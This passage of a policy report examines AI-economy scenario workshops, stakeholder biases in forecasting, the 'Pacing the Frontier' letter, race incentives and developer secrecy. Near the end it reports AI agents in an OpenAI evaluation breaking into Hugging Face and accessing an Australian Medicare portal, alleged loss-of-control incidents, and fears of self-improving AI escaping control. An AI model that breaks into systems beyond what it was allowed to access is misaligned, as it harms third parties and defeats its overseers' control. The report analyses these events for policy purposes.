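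Underemployment would be a better trigger because it includes people who want more hours than they get, so it would rise in both scenarios. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes an earlier Trust scenario in which underemployment rises from 8% to 14% by 2030, which would have set off a trigger at 10%. The same newsletter reports that Anthropic has published an economic policy framework tied to three unemployment scenarios. Depending on how it counts people on short hours, that framework could miss "Slow" as well.

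### Taxes, ownership and borrowed money

Participants agreed that the public should share in the wealth AI creates, but did not agree on how. Those in the American track favoured capital gains and corporate taxes but did not settle on a single mechanism, and some opposed giving the government shares in leading AI companies.

Capital gains tax and corporate tax are familiar, but they could be slow to bring in money in "Fast". Investors usually owe capital gains tax only when they sell, so one whose shares in an AI company rise from $1 billion to $10 billion between 2028 and 2030 owes nothing on the gain while she holds them. Corporate tax falls on profits, and companies can deduct much of what they invest, so a company can become very valuable well before it pays much tax. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the Windfall Trust cites an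 estimate of $755 billion for 2026.

A public shareholding would grow in value with the company from the first day. But the government would be regulating companies whose success it profits from, and it would lose money if the boom turned out to be a bubble. It would also have to sell shares or wait for dividends before it could spend anything. These objections are serious and reasonable, but rejecting ownership stakes leaves the American track with measures that depend on wealth arriving slowly enough to tax.

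How much there would be to share depends heavily on how fast "Fast" is. In the same newsletter, the Windfall Trust summarises a model by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who worked out what AI companies must expect in order for their investment to make sense. Depending on the scenario, GDP in 2030 ends up between 5 and 58 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. If governments collected a quarter of the extra output, they would gain between about 1.3% and 14.5% of GDP. The United States spends around 5% of GDP on Social Security, so the lower figure would pay for a modest expansion of it and the higher one for nearly three more programmes of the same size. (The Trust warns that the upper estimates depend on further productivity booms that nobody should count on, and that the companies may simply be overinvesting.)

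Countries without an AI company to tax face a different problem. Ghana, for example, can't collect capital gains tax from shareholders in California, so it would need transfers from abroad or loans. Participants in the global track were especially wary of loans for countries already heavily in debt, but they didn't agree on an alternative.

However, they objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use. They argued that it makes more sense to deal with risks before deployment, through design and regulation, than to withdraw systems afterwards. This works for faults that testing can find, but less well for effects on employment, which depend on what thousands of employers do with an agent. A reviewer could examine a customer-service agent for months before release and still not know how many people it will replace.

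### Why the measures seemed too small

Many participants left uneasy, suspecting that the measures they had discussed would not be enough for the disruption in the "Fast" scenario. The Partnership on AI treats this unease as a finding in itself and says it will keep testing it.

Some of the unease follows from how the scenario was written. "Fast" is defined as a future in which change outruns tax and welfare systems built for gradual change. The American track then voted to strengthen systems of that kind, through better unemployment insurance, more community college places, and the expansion of Medicare and Social Security. This was sensible, because in "Fast" there might be no time to set up new programmes, but it is not surprising that participants did not feel well prepared.

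The search for measures worth taking in any future probably made this worse. A measure counts as robust only if it is worth its cost in "Slow" as well as in "Fast". Suppose one proposal costs $20 billion a year and helps a little in both futures, while another costs $800 billion and is a waste in "Slow" but prevents mass poverty in "Fast". A group looking for robust actions will keep the first and drop the second, even though the second is needed in "Fast". The appliedAI Institute's European outlook avoided this problem by keeping a separate list of five measures for accelerated progress only. The trigger proposals partly addressed it too, since a trigger lets a government prepare an expensive measure without paying for it in advance.

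### No regrets for whom?

The Partnership on AI called robust actions "no-regrets" actions, as planners often do. The term obscures who might regret them. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) also looks at AI and work in 2030 and ends with a list of no-regret strategies. The Forum based them on its scenarios, an analysis of what these mean for business, and dialogues with chief strategy officers and experts.

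The Forum's strategies include aligning technology with talent, investing in data infrastructure, and investing in "human-AI collaboration and agentic workflows". None of the seven headings mentions unions, taxes or unemployment insurance. An employer may well be glad in any future to have invested in AI agents, but an employee whose work those agents take over would see that investment differently.

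The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Forum was advising businesses and the Washington workshop was addressing society as a whole. Both would describe their measures as sound in every scenario, and both could be right about the people they had in mind, because whether a measure is robust depends on the goals it is judged against. A convenor who invites people with different goals therefore needs to find out what each of them would regret before asking them for no-regrets actions.

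### Harsher premises, larger conclusions

The Windfall Trust had held another workshop in Washington shortly before, at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. More than 40 people from economics, technology and public policy discussed a single scenario for 2030, in which economic growth has nearly doubled and the jump in underemployment has reached people with degrees. They predicted more unrest and lower fertility, and thought that retraining would not be enough. (The Trust planned a further workshop with the Bank of Korea for 8 July.)

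*The Ashby Workshops* (2026), by the American non-profit Fathom, describes how participants responded to a more extreme scenario, in which AI can effectively replace every job by 2030. They arrived with ideas about unemployment insurance, basic income and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for. Fathom suggests that this change may have been the exercise's most important insight.

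The scenarios' premises shaped much of what participants concluded. If AI can do every job, there is no job to retrain for, so participants have to discuss something else. A group told that underemployment has jumped among graduates will naturally doubt that more education is the answer. In all three workshops, participants reached more far-reaching conclusions when they received more severe scenarios. Their conclusions are therefore useful as answers to "what if?" but are poor evidence about what is coming.

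Tabletop exercises depend on their premises in the same way. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 games run by RAND in which players choose how to respond to an AI-caused economic crisis that the designers chose in advance.

Economists outside the workshops don't agree on the premises either. The Windfall Trust reports a Wall Street Journal survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. Jason Furman put the overall effect at "small to zero", while David Autor expected effects within five to ten years and warned that institutions were unprepared. To show that their findings hold whichever economists are right, workshop organizers would have to give some groups a scenario with little job loss and see whether those groups still made the same recommendations.

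### The OECD's trajectories as a common starting point

"Slow" and "Fast" were partly adapted from work by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published in February 2026, sets out four plausible courses for AI progress, from a stall to an acceleration. It draws on expert insights and the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in a trial version and rate AI against human abilities such as language, problem solving and handling objects.

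The experts who advised the OECD contributed to the scenarios themselves, unlike most of the people in Washington five months later. They were there for their knowledge, not to represent groups such as call-centre workers, and their role counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder. That is a defensible choice for a question about technical progress, such as how quickly language models might improve.

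The OECD offers the four trajectories as a baseline for other people's analysis. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, drew on them for its safety assessment, and the Partnership on AI drew on them for a workshop about jobs. No other set of AI scenarios described so far has served two such different purposes for outside organisations, so this is the closest thing yet to a shared set.

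The OECD also has some of what made the climate pathways last. It is a permanent body, its members are governments, and it maintains the indicators itself. Scenarios that use indicators are also easier to check against events than scenarios that use phrases like "progress disappoints". If a scenario gives a numerical level for AI problem-solving in 2030, and systems pass that level in 2027, everyone can see that the scenario is out of date.

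The OECD's trajectories lack users who need them as much as climate modellers need emissions pathways. The Partnership on AI could easily have invented its own two rates of AI progress. It also adapted the OECD's range freely, keeping a slowdown and an acceleration, dropping the stall and the continuation of the present rate, and adding job losses and concentrated wealth. If another organisation picks a different pair and adds different social effects, readers will have trouble comparing the two sets of scenarios, even though both cite the OECD. Each user should therefore say which trajectory it started from and list what it changed.

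### Starting from a future people want

The Washington workshop worked backward from 2030 to 2026, starting from two futures that nobody had asked for. An earlier Washington workshop, held by RAND and the Long Run Institute in June 2024, started from hopes and combined backcasting with the study of history. The proceedings (RAND, 2025) describe this combination as new and compare AI with metallurgy, the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

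In backcasting, people work backward from a happy ending and tend to allow too little time for each step. Historical examples can correct this. Congress passed its first law on steamboat safety in 1838, but boilers went on exploding, and a much stronger law followed in 1852. A group whose hopeful 2030 scenario requires effective inspection of AI systems by 2028 would have to explain why two years will be enough this time. It may have good reasons, for instance that regulators can copy methods from other industries.

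A group that chooses the future its scenario leads to has more control over the scenario than one that is given "Slow" and "Fast", but its members must first agree on what they want. With both the AFL-CIO and OpenAI taking part, reaching that agreement could have taken the whole two days, so the Partnership on AI's decision to bring finished scenarios is understandable.

### Who could change the future under discussion

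In most of these exercises, participants could change the recommendations but not the scenarios. This was true of the people in Washington who were not on the steering committee (about 27, if all the committee's members attended), the Windfall Trust's earlier guests, Fathom's guests, and the players in RAND's games. GO-Science's public workshops had worked the same way. Among the exercises on AI, the citizens in Nigeria, Japan and Germany had the most control over the scenarios, since they wrote their own. They also had the least power to carry out what they proposed.

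The steering committee was an exception, as the Partnership on AI credits its members with input into both the scenarios and the draft recommendations. Three labour representatives and four people from AI companies therefore had a chance to influence both before the workshop began. The organisers also planned to refine and expand the two scenarios in a report for autumn 2026, written by the Windfall Trust with the Partnership on AI. They planned a separate report on the recommendations by the end of the year.

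Participants' influence over the scenarios matters because whoever writes a scenario chooses what causes change in it. In both "Slow" and "Fast", AI advances at a preset speed, workers feel the effects, and collective bargaining appears afterwards as a possible remedy. Yet the Partnership on AI had said that it wanted people who understand how worker power can shape technology. A union negotiator might have written a third scenario, in which contracts signed in 2027 determine which tasks employers may automate, and thereby affect employment in 2030. An engineer from a frontier developer might have objected that robots improve too soon in "Fast".

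Such changes would take perhaps two hours at the start of a workshop. Each track could propose amendments to the scenarios, and the organisers could accept those that are plausible and consistent and publish the rest with reasons for rejecting them. The Partnership on AI would find its tracks somewhat harder to compare, but it would learn whether unions and developers disagree about what should be done or about what will happen.

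## Can parties with opposed stakes agree on scenarios?

A union negotiator and an engineer at an AI company may disagree about 2030 because they know different things, but also because each has something to gain from what officials believe. A ministry that plans for mass layoffs will listen to unions, and one that plans for a narrow American lead over China will hesitate to delay an AI product. Scenarios are not binding, but they influence which measures look sensible, so the people who write them have reasons other than plausibility to argue over them.

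### Who gains from which future

For each party, the table lists one future it would probably like officials to take seriously and one it would rather they ignored. These entries are inferences about incentives, and a party can sincerely believe in the future that suits it.

| Party | Helpful if officials believe it | Harmful if officials believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | AI soon transforms the economy, so the companies deserve capital and support | Progress stalls, or a company loses control of its own system |
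| Makers of open models | A few closed providers dominate the market and then fail | Criminals use an open model in a large attack |
| Workers | Employers cut jobs that bargaining could have protected | New jobs appear for everyone without any help |
| US government | China is close behind, which justifies limits on chip exports | An American system causes a disaster that only international rules could have prevented |
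| Chinese government | Two equal powers manage AI together | Chinese models drive a wave of cyberattacks, which justifies tighter limits |
| States without frontier developers | Foreign suppliers cut them off, so they need shared access | Washington and Beijing settle the rules between them |
| Safety groups | AI systems improve themselves until nobody can control them | Ordinary commercial incentives keep AI safe |

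A plateau in AI progress would hurt many people besides the developers. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the story that AI will succeed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anyone whose pension is invested in those shares has a reason to find a plateau implausible.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, the day before the Partnership on AI's workshop opened in Washington, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints it in full. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also write that competition discourages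 any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the frontier, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. Of 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly later count, set against staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, so organisers who want frank views from employees will probably have to protect them too.

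Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has taken the opposite view of coordination. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he argued in September that each company can slow itself when safety requires it, and has good reasons to, because users avoid agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking rivals to do the same. In August, however, he had written that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could seriously compromise the American lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. These claims are compatible, since a delay at one company leaves the others free to continue, but his warning about a one-month delay is less convincing because his own company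 survived a delay of several months.

Meta was also catching up. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October Meta released models that Zuckerberg said had reached the frontier, and that he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. A slowdown agreed in July could have kept Meta behind its rivals, so Meta had a stake unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

Others at Meta see this differently. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' letter. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that keep building better versions of themselves. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes his view that the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path".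 A convenor who invites "Meta" could hear very different accounts of the future depending on who comes.

### Open models, two governments and the rest

Four days before the employees' letter, 235 companies published another, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes it as a Microsoft initiative to prevent limits on open models. The companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can examine and repair open ones. They also defended distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei replied for the company, warning of cyberattacks, biological attacks and powerful models in the hands of authoritarian governments. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but said Anthropic had never advocated banning open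 models.

Nvidia, which signed the open-weights letter, sells chips to most of the industry and would sell fewer in a slowdown. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that safety is an engineering problem and that this reduces the need for new rules or slower development, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on some narrow measures while they compete. In September, they agreed to open a dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its purposes include sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury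 Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also called American companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions four days earlier.

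VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the military agreement. It also quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". His government might accept a scenario in which an AI error starts a crisis, since both countries would lose, but reject one in which a global regulator prevents the crisis.

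States without frontier developers can lose access to AI models because of decisions made in other countries. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. A hospital in Accra that had built a service on either model would have lost it without any say. These states may not have much say in pacing either. Mowshowitz's post includes the suggestion that a mechanism could begin with the United States and China, then add countries that those two would obviously sway.

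Workers need officials to take job losses seriously without thinking them inevitable. The Partnership on AI reports that the US Department of Labor used the Partnership's 2023 guidelines on shared prosperity as a "north star" for principles on job quality. Unions have a practical reason to care about the assumptions in the next version, since those assumptions can affect official policy.

The attention and donations that safety groups receive depend on people believing that the danger is real. A convenor should therefore scrutinize them as closely as a company, even though most would presumably be delighted to be wrong. They also disagree about how much to ask for. The Future of Life Institute's statement of late 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it, whereas the employees asked for much less. The AI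 Safety Newsletter reports that the statement has more than 50,000 signatories.

### How a small bias spoils advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard model of advice from an interested party. An adviser knows a fact that an official does not, and can say anything about it without penalty. Suppose the fact is the share of AI research that AI systems will do in 2030, and the official considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She wants to act on the true share, while the adviser wants her to act on the true share plus 0.05. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the figure she acts on and the figure they wanted, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

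An exact report can't be credible here. If the official believed whatever she heard, an adviser who knew that the figure was 0.40 would report 0.45. She would learn to subtract 0.05, so he would report 0.50, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can credibly report only which of several ranges contains the truth. Under the assumptions used here, each range is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. For a bias *b* and *N* ranges, *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives the length of the first as:

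(1 − 2*b* × *N* × (*N* − 1)) / *N*

With a bias of 0.05 and three ranges, the first range has a length of 0.4/3, or about 0.13. With four ranges, its length would be negative, so three is the maximum. The three ranges are 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1, and the official acts on the midpoint of the range she hears, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At the first cut-off, the adviser knows that the truth is 0.133 and wants her to choose 0.183. That is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300, so he has no reason to prefer reporting the first range or the second.

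The number of credible messages falls quickly as the bias grows. In *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), the adviser can send three credible messages only if the bias is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At 1/4 or more, nothing he says is informative.

Even with the small bias, the official's typical error (the root of the average squared error) is about 0.13, more than twice the bias, though it would be 0.29 with no advice at all. Her mistakes also hurt the adviser, because they take her decision further from the one he wanted. He would be better off if he could prove what he knows.

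The ranges also show which statements deserve most attention. An adviser who wants the official to believe a higher number is precise about low values and vague about high ones, and an adviser with the opposite bias does the reverse. A developer that wants officials to see slightly less danger than there is will therefore be most informative when it reports a lot of danger, and a safety group will be most informative when it reports little. Under the Chatham House Rule, readers can't tell whether a statement went against the speaker's interest, because they don't know who made it.

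### What happens in a room full of advisers

Nobody knows what AI will do in 2030, so part of any disagreement is honest, and the model leaves this out. The model also assumes that the audience knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it. Ottaviani and Squintani explain that this assumption makes deception impossible in the standard analysis, but that a naive audience can still be deceived. A county official attending her first AI workshop may not know what each company wants her to believe.

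A workshop also has many advisers. Suppose the official hears separately from two advisers, one with a bias of +0.05 and the other with a bias of −0.05. If each reports as though he were the only adviser, the second adviser's cut-offs are at about 0.53 and 0.87. She can combine the two reports to place the truth in one of five ranges, which cuts her typical error from 0.13 to about 0.08. In practice each adviser would take the other's report into account, so this example only illustrates why opposed interests can be useful.

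Putting everyone in the same room can make people less frank. *Who Says What* (2026) extends the model to several players and finds that communication becomes more informative in some cases. But when people speak in public, two players with almost the same interests can't be almost fully open if a third player's interests are far from theirs. In an example from *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, adding a witness raises an effective bias from δ to δ + δ². A bias of 0.08 would become 0.0864, just over the 1/12 limit for sending three credible messages, so the adviser could send only two. An engineer and a government tester who agree about nearly everything may likewise speak less freely in front of a hostile senator's aide, so convenors can interview participants privately before the workshop.

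Repeated dealings also help. An adviser who expects to return every quarter has a reputation to protect, and the official can compare last year's claims with what happened. Verification helps even more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes, one in which people can lie freely and one in which others can verify every claim, so people can withhold information but can't lie. Most statements in an AI workshop fall between these. A company can hardly lie about a model that anyone can test, but it can make optimistic claims about next year's model that no one can check yet.

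### The same measure for different reasons

Opposed parties don't always need to settle who is right. In an invented example, a government can choose one of three measures for jobs, and everyone agrees on how well each would work if AI advances slowly and if it advances quickly.

| Measure | Slow future | Fast future |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 10 | −20 |
| Insurance triggered by job losses | 8 | 5 |
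| Emergency measures only | −5 | 12 |

If *p* is the probability of the fast future, the average result is 10 − 30*p* for training, 8 − 3*p* for insurance and −5 + 17*p* for emergency measures. Insurance beats training when *p* is above 2/27, about 7%, and beats emergency measures when *p* is below 65%. A company economist who puts the fast future at 15% and a union economist who puts it at 60% should therefore both choose the insurance, and neither has to change their forecast to agree on it.

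Insurance is the best choice only because nobody knows which future is coming. Training would do better by 2 points in the slow future, and emergency measures would do better by 7 in the fast one, so people who have agreed to insurance may well regret it later.

The parties stop agreeing when one of them is sure enough that the fast future will or won't happen. For someone who gives it a 5% chance, training is the best choice, and for someone who gives it 80%, emergency measures are. Parties can also disagree because they value the same result differently, which is harder to fix. Suppose employers pay for the insurance, so it is worth 6 points less to them in both futures. They now prefer it only if they put the chance of the fast future between about 30% and 35%. A company at 15% and a union at 60% no longer agree, and evidence about the speed of AI would bring them together only if it moved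 the company into that narrow range, so they need to bargain over who pays.

"Pacing the Frontier" has a similar structure. Mowshowitz collects comments from signatories whose expectations differ widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether or when slowing down will be necessary, and another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, is "not in favor of stopping". All three want the tools to exist. The letter leaves open who would decide to use them and on what evidence, and the signatories would probably disagree on those questions.

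Parties can also accept a scenario and reject the measure. Wang's essay suggests that Meta's leaders could accept a scenario in which self-improving AI escapes control, and Zuckerberg has urged all companies to spend most of their computing power on serving users instead of racing towards self-improving AI. Meta differs from Anthropic mainly on whether companies need a pact to avoid that outcome. A shared scenario could at least make this disagreement clear, which would be more useful than another argument about whether the danger is real.

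### Would consensus remove the worst cases?

If each of the seven parties in the table of stakes could strike out one scenario, developers would probably remove the one in which a company loses control of its system, open-model makers would remove the one in which someone uses an open model in an attack, and so on. No party would object to the remaining scenarios, but they would be of little use to a ministry preparing for trouble.

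Something similar happens with joint statements. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the employees' letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He objected that the phrase "emerging risks" covers both models that break into other companies' systems and machines that replace humanity, so readers can think signatories mean the first when they mean the second. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to make it ambiguous, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

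That is a reasonable defence of a letter, because everyone must sign the same text. A set of scenarios has several texts, so nobody has to soften the frightening one to keep a sceptic in the group. The group can include any future that at least two parties find plausible and nobody can show to be inconsistent, and record who doubts it. Participants then have to agree only that the set is fit to use, even if they don't believe every story in it. The Mont Fleur group did this with futures that challenged its own members' hopes.

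The rule doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone still has to choose which few futures go into the set. A convenor could reserve one place for the future that would do the most damage if nobody prepared for it, no matter how few participants expect it.

### Can money buy the storyline?

Well-funded parties can send people to every meeting, pay for research between meetings, and offer to write the first draft. Axios reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the language of the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The letter appeared as a statement by employees, and most readers would not have guessed that a company whose conduct it concerns had influenced the wording.

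The company's defenders could reply that OpenAI helped write a request for tools that governments might one day use to restrain it, and that a company is more likely to honour words it helped choose. This is partly convincing, but OpenAI gives up nothing for now, and a company that expects regulation has a strong interest in helping to design it. Publishing the drafts and showing who made each change would let readers judge for themselves.

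Balancing the number of seats among the parties is a poor safeguard, because one participant can remove a whole class of futures by persuading the group that two outcomes are incompatible. For example, a company that releases open models might argue that such models rule out large-scale misuse, and a competitor with closed models might argue that open models rule out safety. Convenors should ask for evidence for every exclusion and have a party that would lose from the exclusion check that evidence. They should also pay representatives of unions and small states for their time, since company engineers attend on salary.

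### Can a scenario start a race?

The third objection is that officials and executives who read about a race will expect one and start racing. Whether this is right depends on the incentives. Suppose two developers each get 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios calls the real situation. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so reading a scenario about a racing rival wouldn't change its choice.

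Now suppose that a developer racing alone gets only 8, because it may lose control of what it builds. Holding back is then the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below one in three. A developer that puts the chance at 25% expects 7.5 from holding back and 7 from racing. If a vivid scenario raises its estimate to 40%, it expects 6 from holding back and 6.4 from racing, so it races. In this case the scenario can help bring about the race it describes.

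The employees' letter suggests that many people inside the companies are closer to the second case, since the employees say that competition stops each company from slowing down alone. But a slowdown needs nearly every company to take part. Forlini calls this the weakest-link problem, with Meta as the obvious weak link. If each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%.

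Leaving the race out would be worse, because it may already be happening and officials need to prepare for it. A convenor can pair it with a future in which the rivals hold back, and can explain in detail what made the difference, such as inspectors both sides trusted. A race scenario can also discourage racing if it shows the winner doing badly, which would move a developer from the first set of payoffs to the second. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. The transport experts shifted towards whichever future they had spent a morning discussing, which is a good reason not to show officials the race alone.

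### Where to put the companies

Excluding the companies, as the Centre for Future Generations did, protects the drafters from pressure and makes the result easier to defend to people who distrust the industry. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official loses nothing by excluding an adviser whose bias is 0.25 or more, because the official would have learned nothing from him. If the bias is 0.05, the official loses advice that would have removed about four-fifths of the official's average squared error.

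A company's bias also depends on the question. A company is probably only slightly biased about how many chips a training run needs, but very biased about whether a government should be able to stop the run. Convenors could therefore take companies' evidence on the first kind of question and exclude companies from decisions on the second.

Including industry as a minority, as the Partnership on AI did, keeps it from imposing its preferences on issues such as taxes in a vote. But industry can still steer the discussion if no other participant can check its claims about, for example, next year's AI agents. Inviting rival developers helps, because each has an interest in correcting the others, and so does inviting someone who tests models professionally.

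The third option is to publish rival versions side by side. Willison put the letters of July 2026 together, so readers could easily see that OpenAI had signed the letter on open weights and its chief scientist had signed the one on pacing, while Anthropic had answered the open-weights letter with its own statement. A joint text would have hidden these differences. But the 235 companies wrote mostly about the dangers of concentration and Anthropic mostly about misuse, so readers can't tell how far they disagree about the facts.

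A convenor could solve this by giving each side the same question. For example, each could describe the twelve months after an open model matches the best closed one in March 2029. If both describe a wave of cyberattacks and differ only on whether defenders using the same open model can stop it, researchers can start testing that.

For most scenarios in a set, the best approach is probably to include companies as a minority of the participants, with no veto over which futures stay in. For the few questions on which the stakes are too high for the parties to agree on one text, each side can write its own version. The US and Chinese governments could try this on a subject they have already discussed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Each government could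 write a scenario about the same false alarm, and the two could then compare when each expected the other to pick up the phone.

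## How does secrecy among AI developers limit the exercise?

An engineer from a frontier developer who joins a scenario workshop may know how much of the company's research its AI systems did last month, but may have signed a contract not to disclose it. Climate researchers start from public emissions data, while a group writing scenarios of advanced AI can be wrong about the present as well as the future. The forecasting workshop that Lifland helped run asked for no proprietary information, which helps participants avoid breaching confidentiality but excludes some of what they know best.

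### What developers withhold

| What developers withhold | Why | Scenario variables it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals could copy them | How fast AI improves, what it costs, how soon rivals and open models catch up |
| Security-sensitive findings, such as a working method of attack | Criminals or hostile states could use them | Misuse, and how well safeguards hold |
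| Incidents | The company is still investigating, or fears lawsuits and bad publicity | How often developers lose control of AI, and how governments respond |
| Plans for unreleased models, and their results | Rivals could react early | Where AI stands today, and when it automates research |
| Matters under contract | Someone has promised a customer, supplier or employer | Adoption, and the supply of chips |
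| Matters under securities or competition law | Telling only some people can be illegal | Investment, and whether companies can coordinate |

Some of this secrecy protects the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because malicious actors could use some of it, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, and a company that cites security may also be protecting its market share.

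Scenario writers don't need most of the details that developers keep secret. They need to know whether AI can find serious flaws in hospital software, but not which flaws it has found. Secrecy mainly limits the exercise when developers withhold broad facts, such as how capable the next model is or how much research AI already does.

The law limits what people can share even when they want to talk. In the United States, a listed company generally can't give selected investors important news before it tells the public, and a workshop guest who trades shares based on something an engineer accidentally revealed could be guilty of insider trading. A convenor who invites pension funds and developers to the same session should therefore ask a lawyer to review the agenda first.

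### Who knew what, and when

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders could verify those results without using the model. OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. But a scenario group can't judge how good the model is at research in general even from verified proofs. The group would need to know how many problems the model failed on, how much computing power it used and how much people helped, and only OpenAI can supply all of this.

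In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic published figures closer to what scenario writers need, estimating that its Claude models led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Partnership on AI's guests in Washington discussed "Slow" and "Fast" in July, before these figures were available. The figures are hard to use because Anthropic chose the definition of "lead" and used its own models to make the ratings. Another developer could count the same work differently and report half as much.

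Even developers can be late to find out about incidents involving their own systems, and disclosure rules can't help with facts that nobody has discovered yet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A scenario group that met on 18 July might not have learned who was responsible even if it had invited OpenAI's best-informed engineer.

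The people affected by an incident can also learn of it late. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that emerged after the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and Australia's government heard about it only after a delay. A scenario in which ministers respond to an incident on the day it happens therefore assumes that they are told promptly, which may not happen.

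ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that number, and it may include minor cases. If it is roughly right, a group that estimated the rate of incidents from newspaper stories would have guessed far too low.

### A rule that hides the wrong thing

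Convenors often rely on the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This protects a civil servant who thinks her minister is mistaken, because the opinion is harmless if nobody outside the room knows it is hers. It does not protect a developer's trade secrets, because everyone in the room may use them, and that harms the developer even if nobody reveals the source.

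The rule also protects identity poorly when there are few candidates. If someone reports that "one developer" will finish a much larger training run in March, and only four developers sent people, rivals can probably guess which one. The rule also doesn't release employees from their contracts. It helps developers' staff give candid opinions, for instance that their own company would not slow down alone, but gives them no safe way to share facts.

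### What an average gives away

A convenor who wants facts can ask developers to report them confidentially to an intermediary, who publishes only a summary. Suppose four developers report that AI systems do 10, 20, 30 and 60% of their research, and the intermediary publishes the mean, 30%. The fourth developer can multiply the mean by four to get 120, subtract its own 60, and divide the remainder by three to find that its rivals average 20%. The summary has then shown it that it is well ahead of the typical rival, which its rivals would want to hide.

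If only two developers report, each can calculate the other's exact share from the published mean. For example, if they report 30% and 60%, the mean is 45%, and each can double it and subtract its own share to get the other's. If four report, any three that pool their shares can calculate the fourth's in a similar way.

Repeating the survey creates another leak. If a fifth developer joins next quarter and the mean falls from 30% to 28%, the sum of the reported figures has risen from 120 to 140. Even an outsider who believes the other four figures haven't changed can work out that the newcomer reported 20%. Cryptographic methods can let companies calculate a mean without showing their figures to an intermediary, but they don't prevent this inference, which relies only on the published means and the number of participants.

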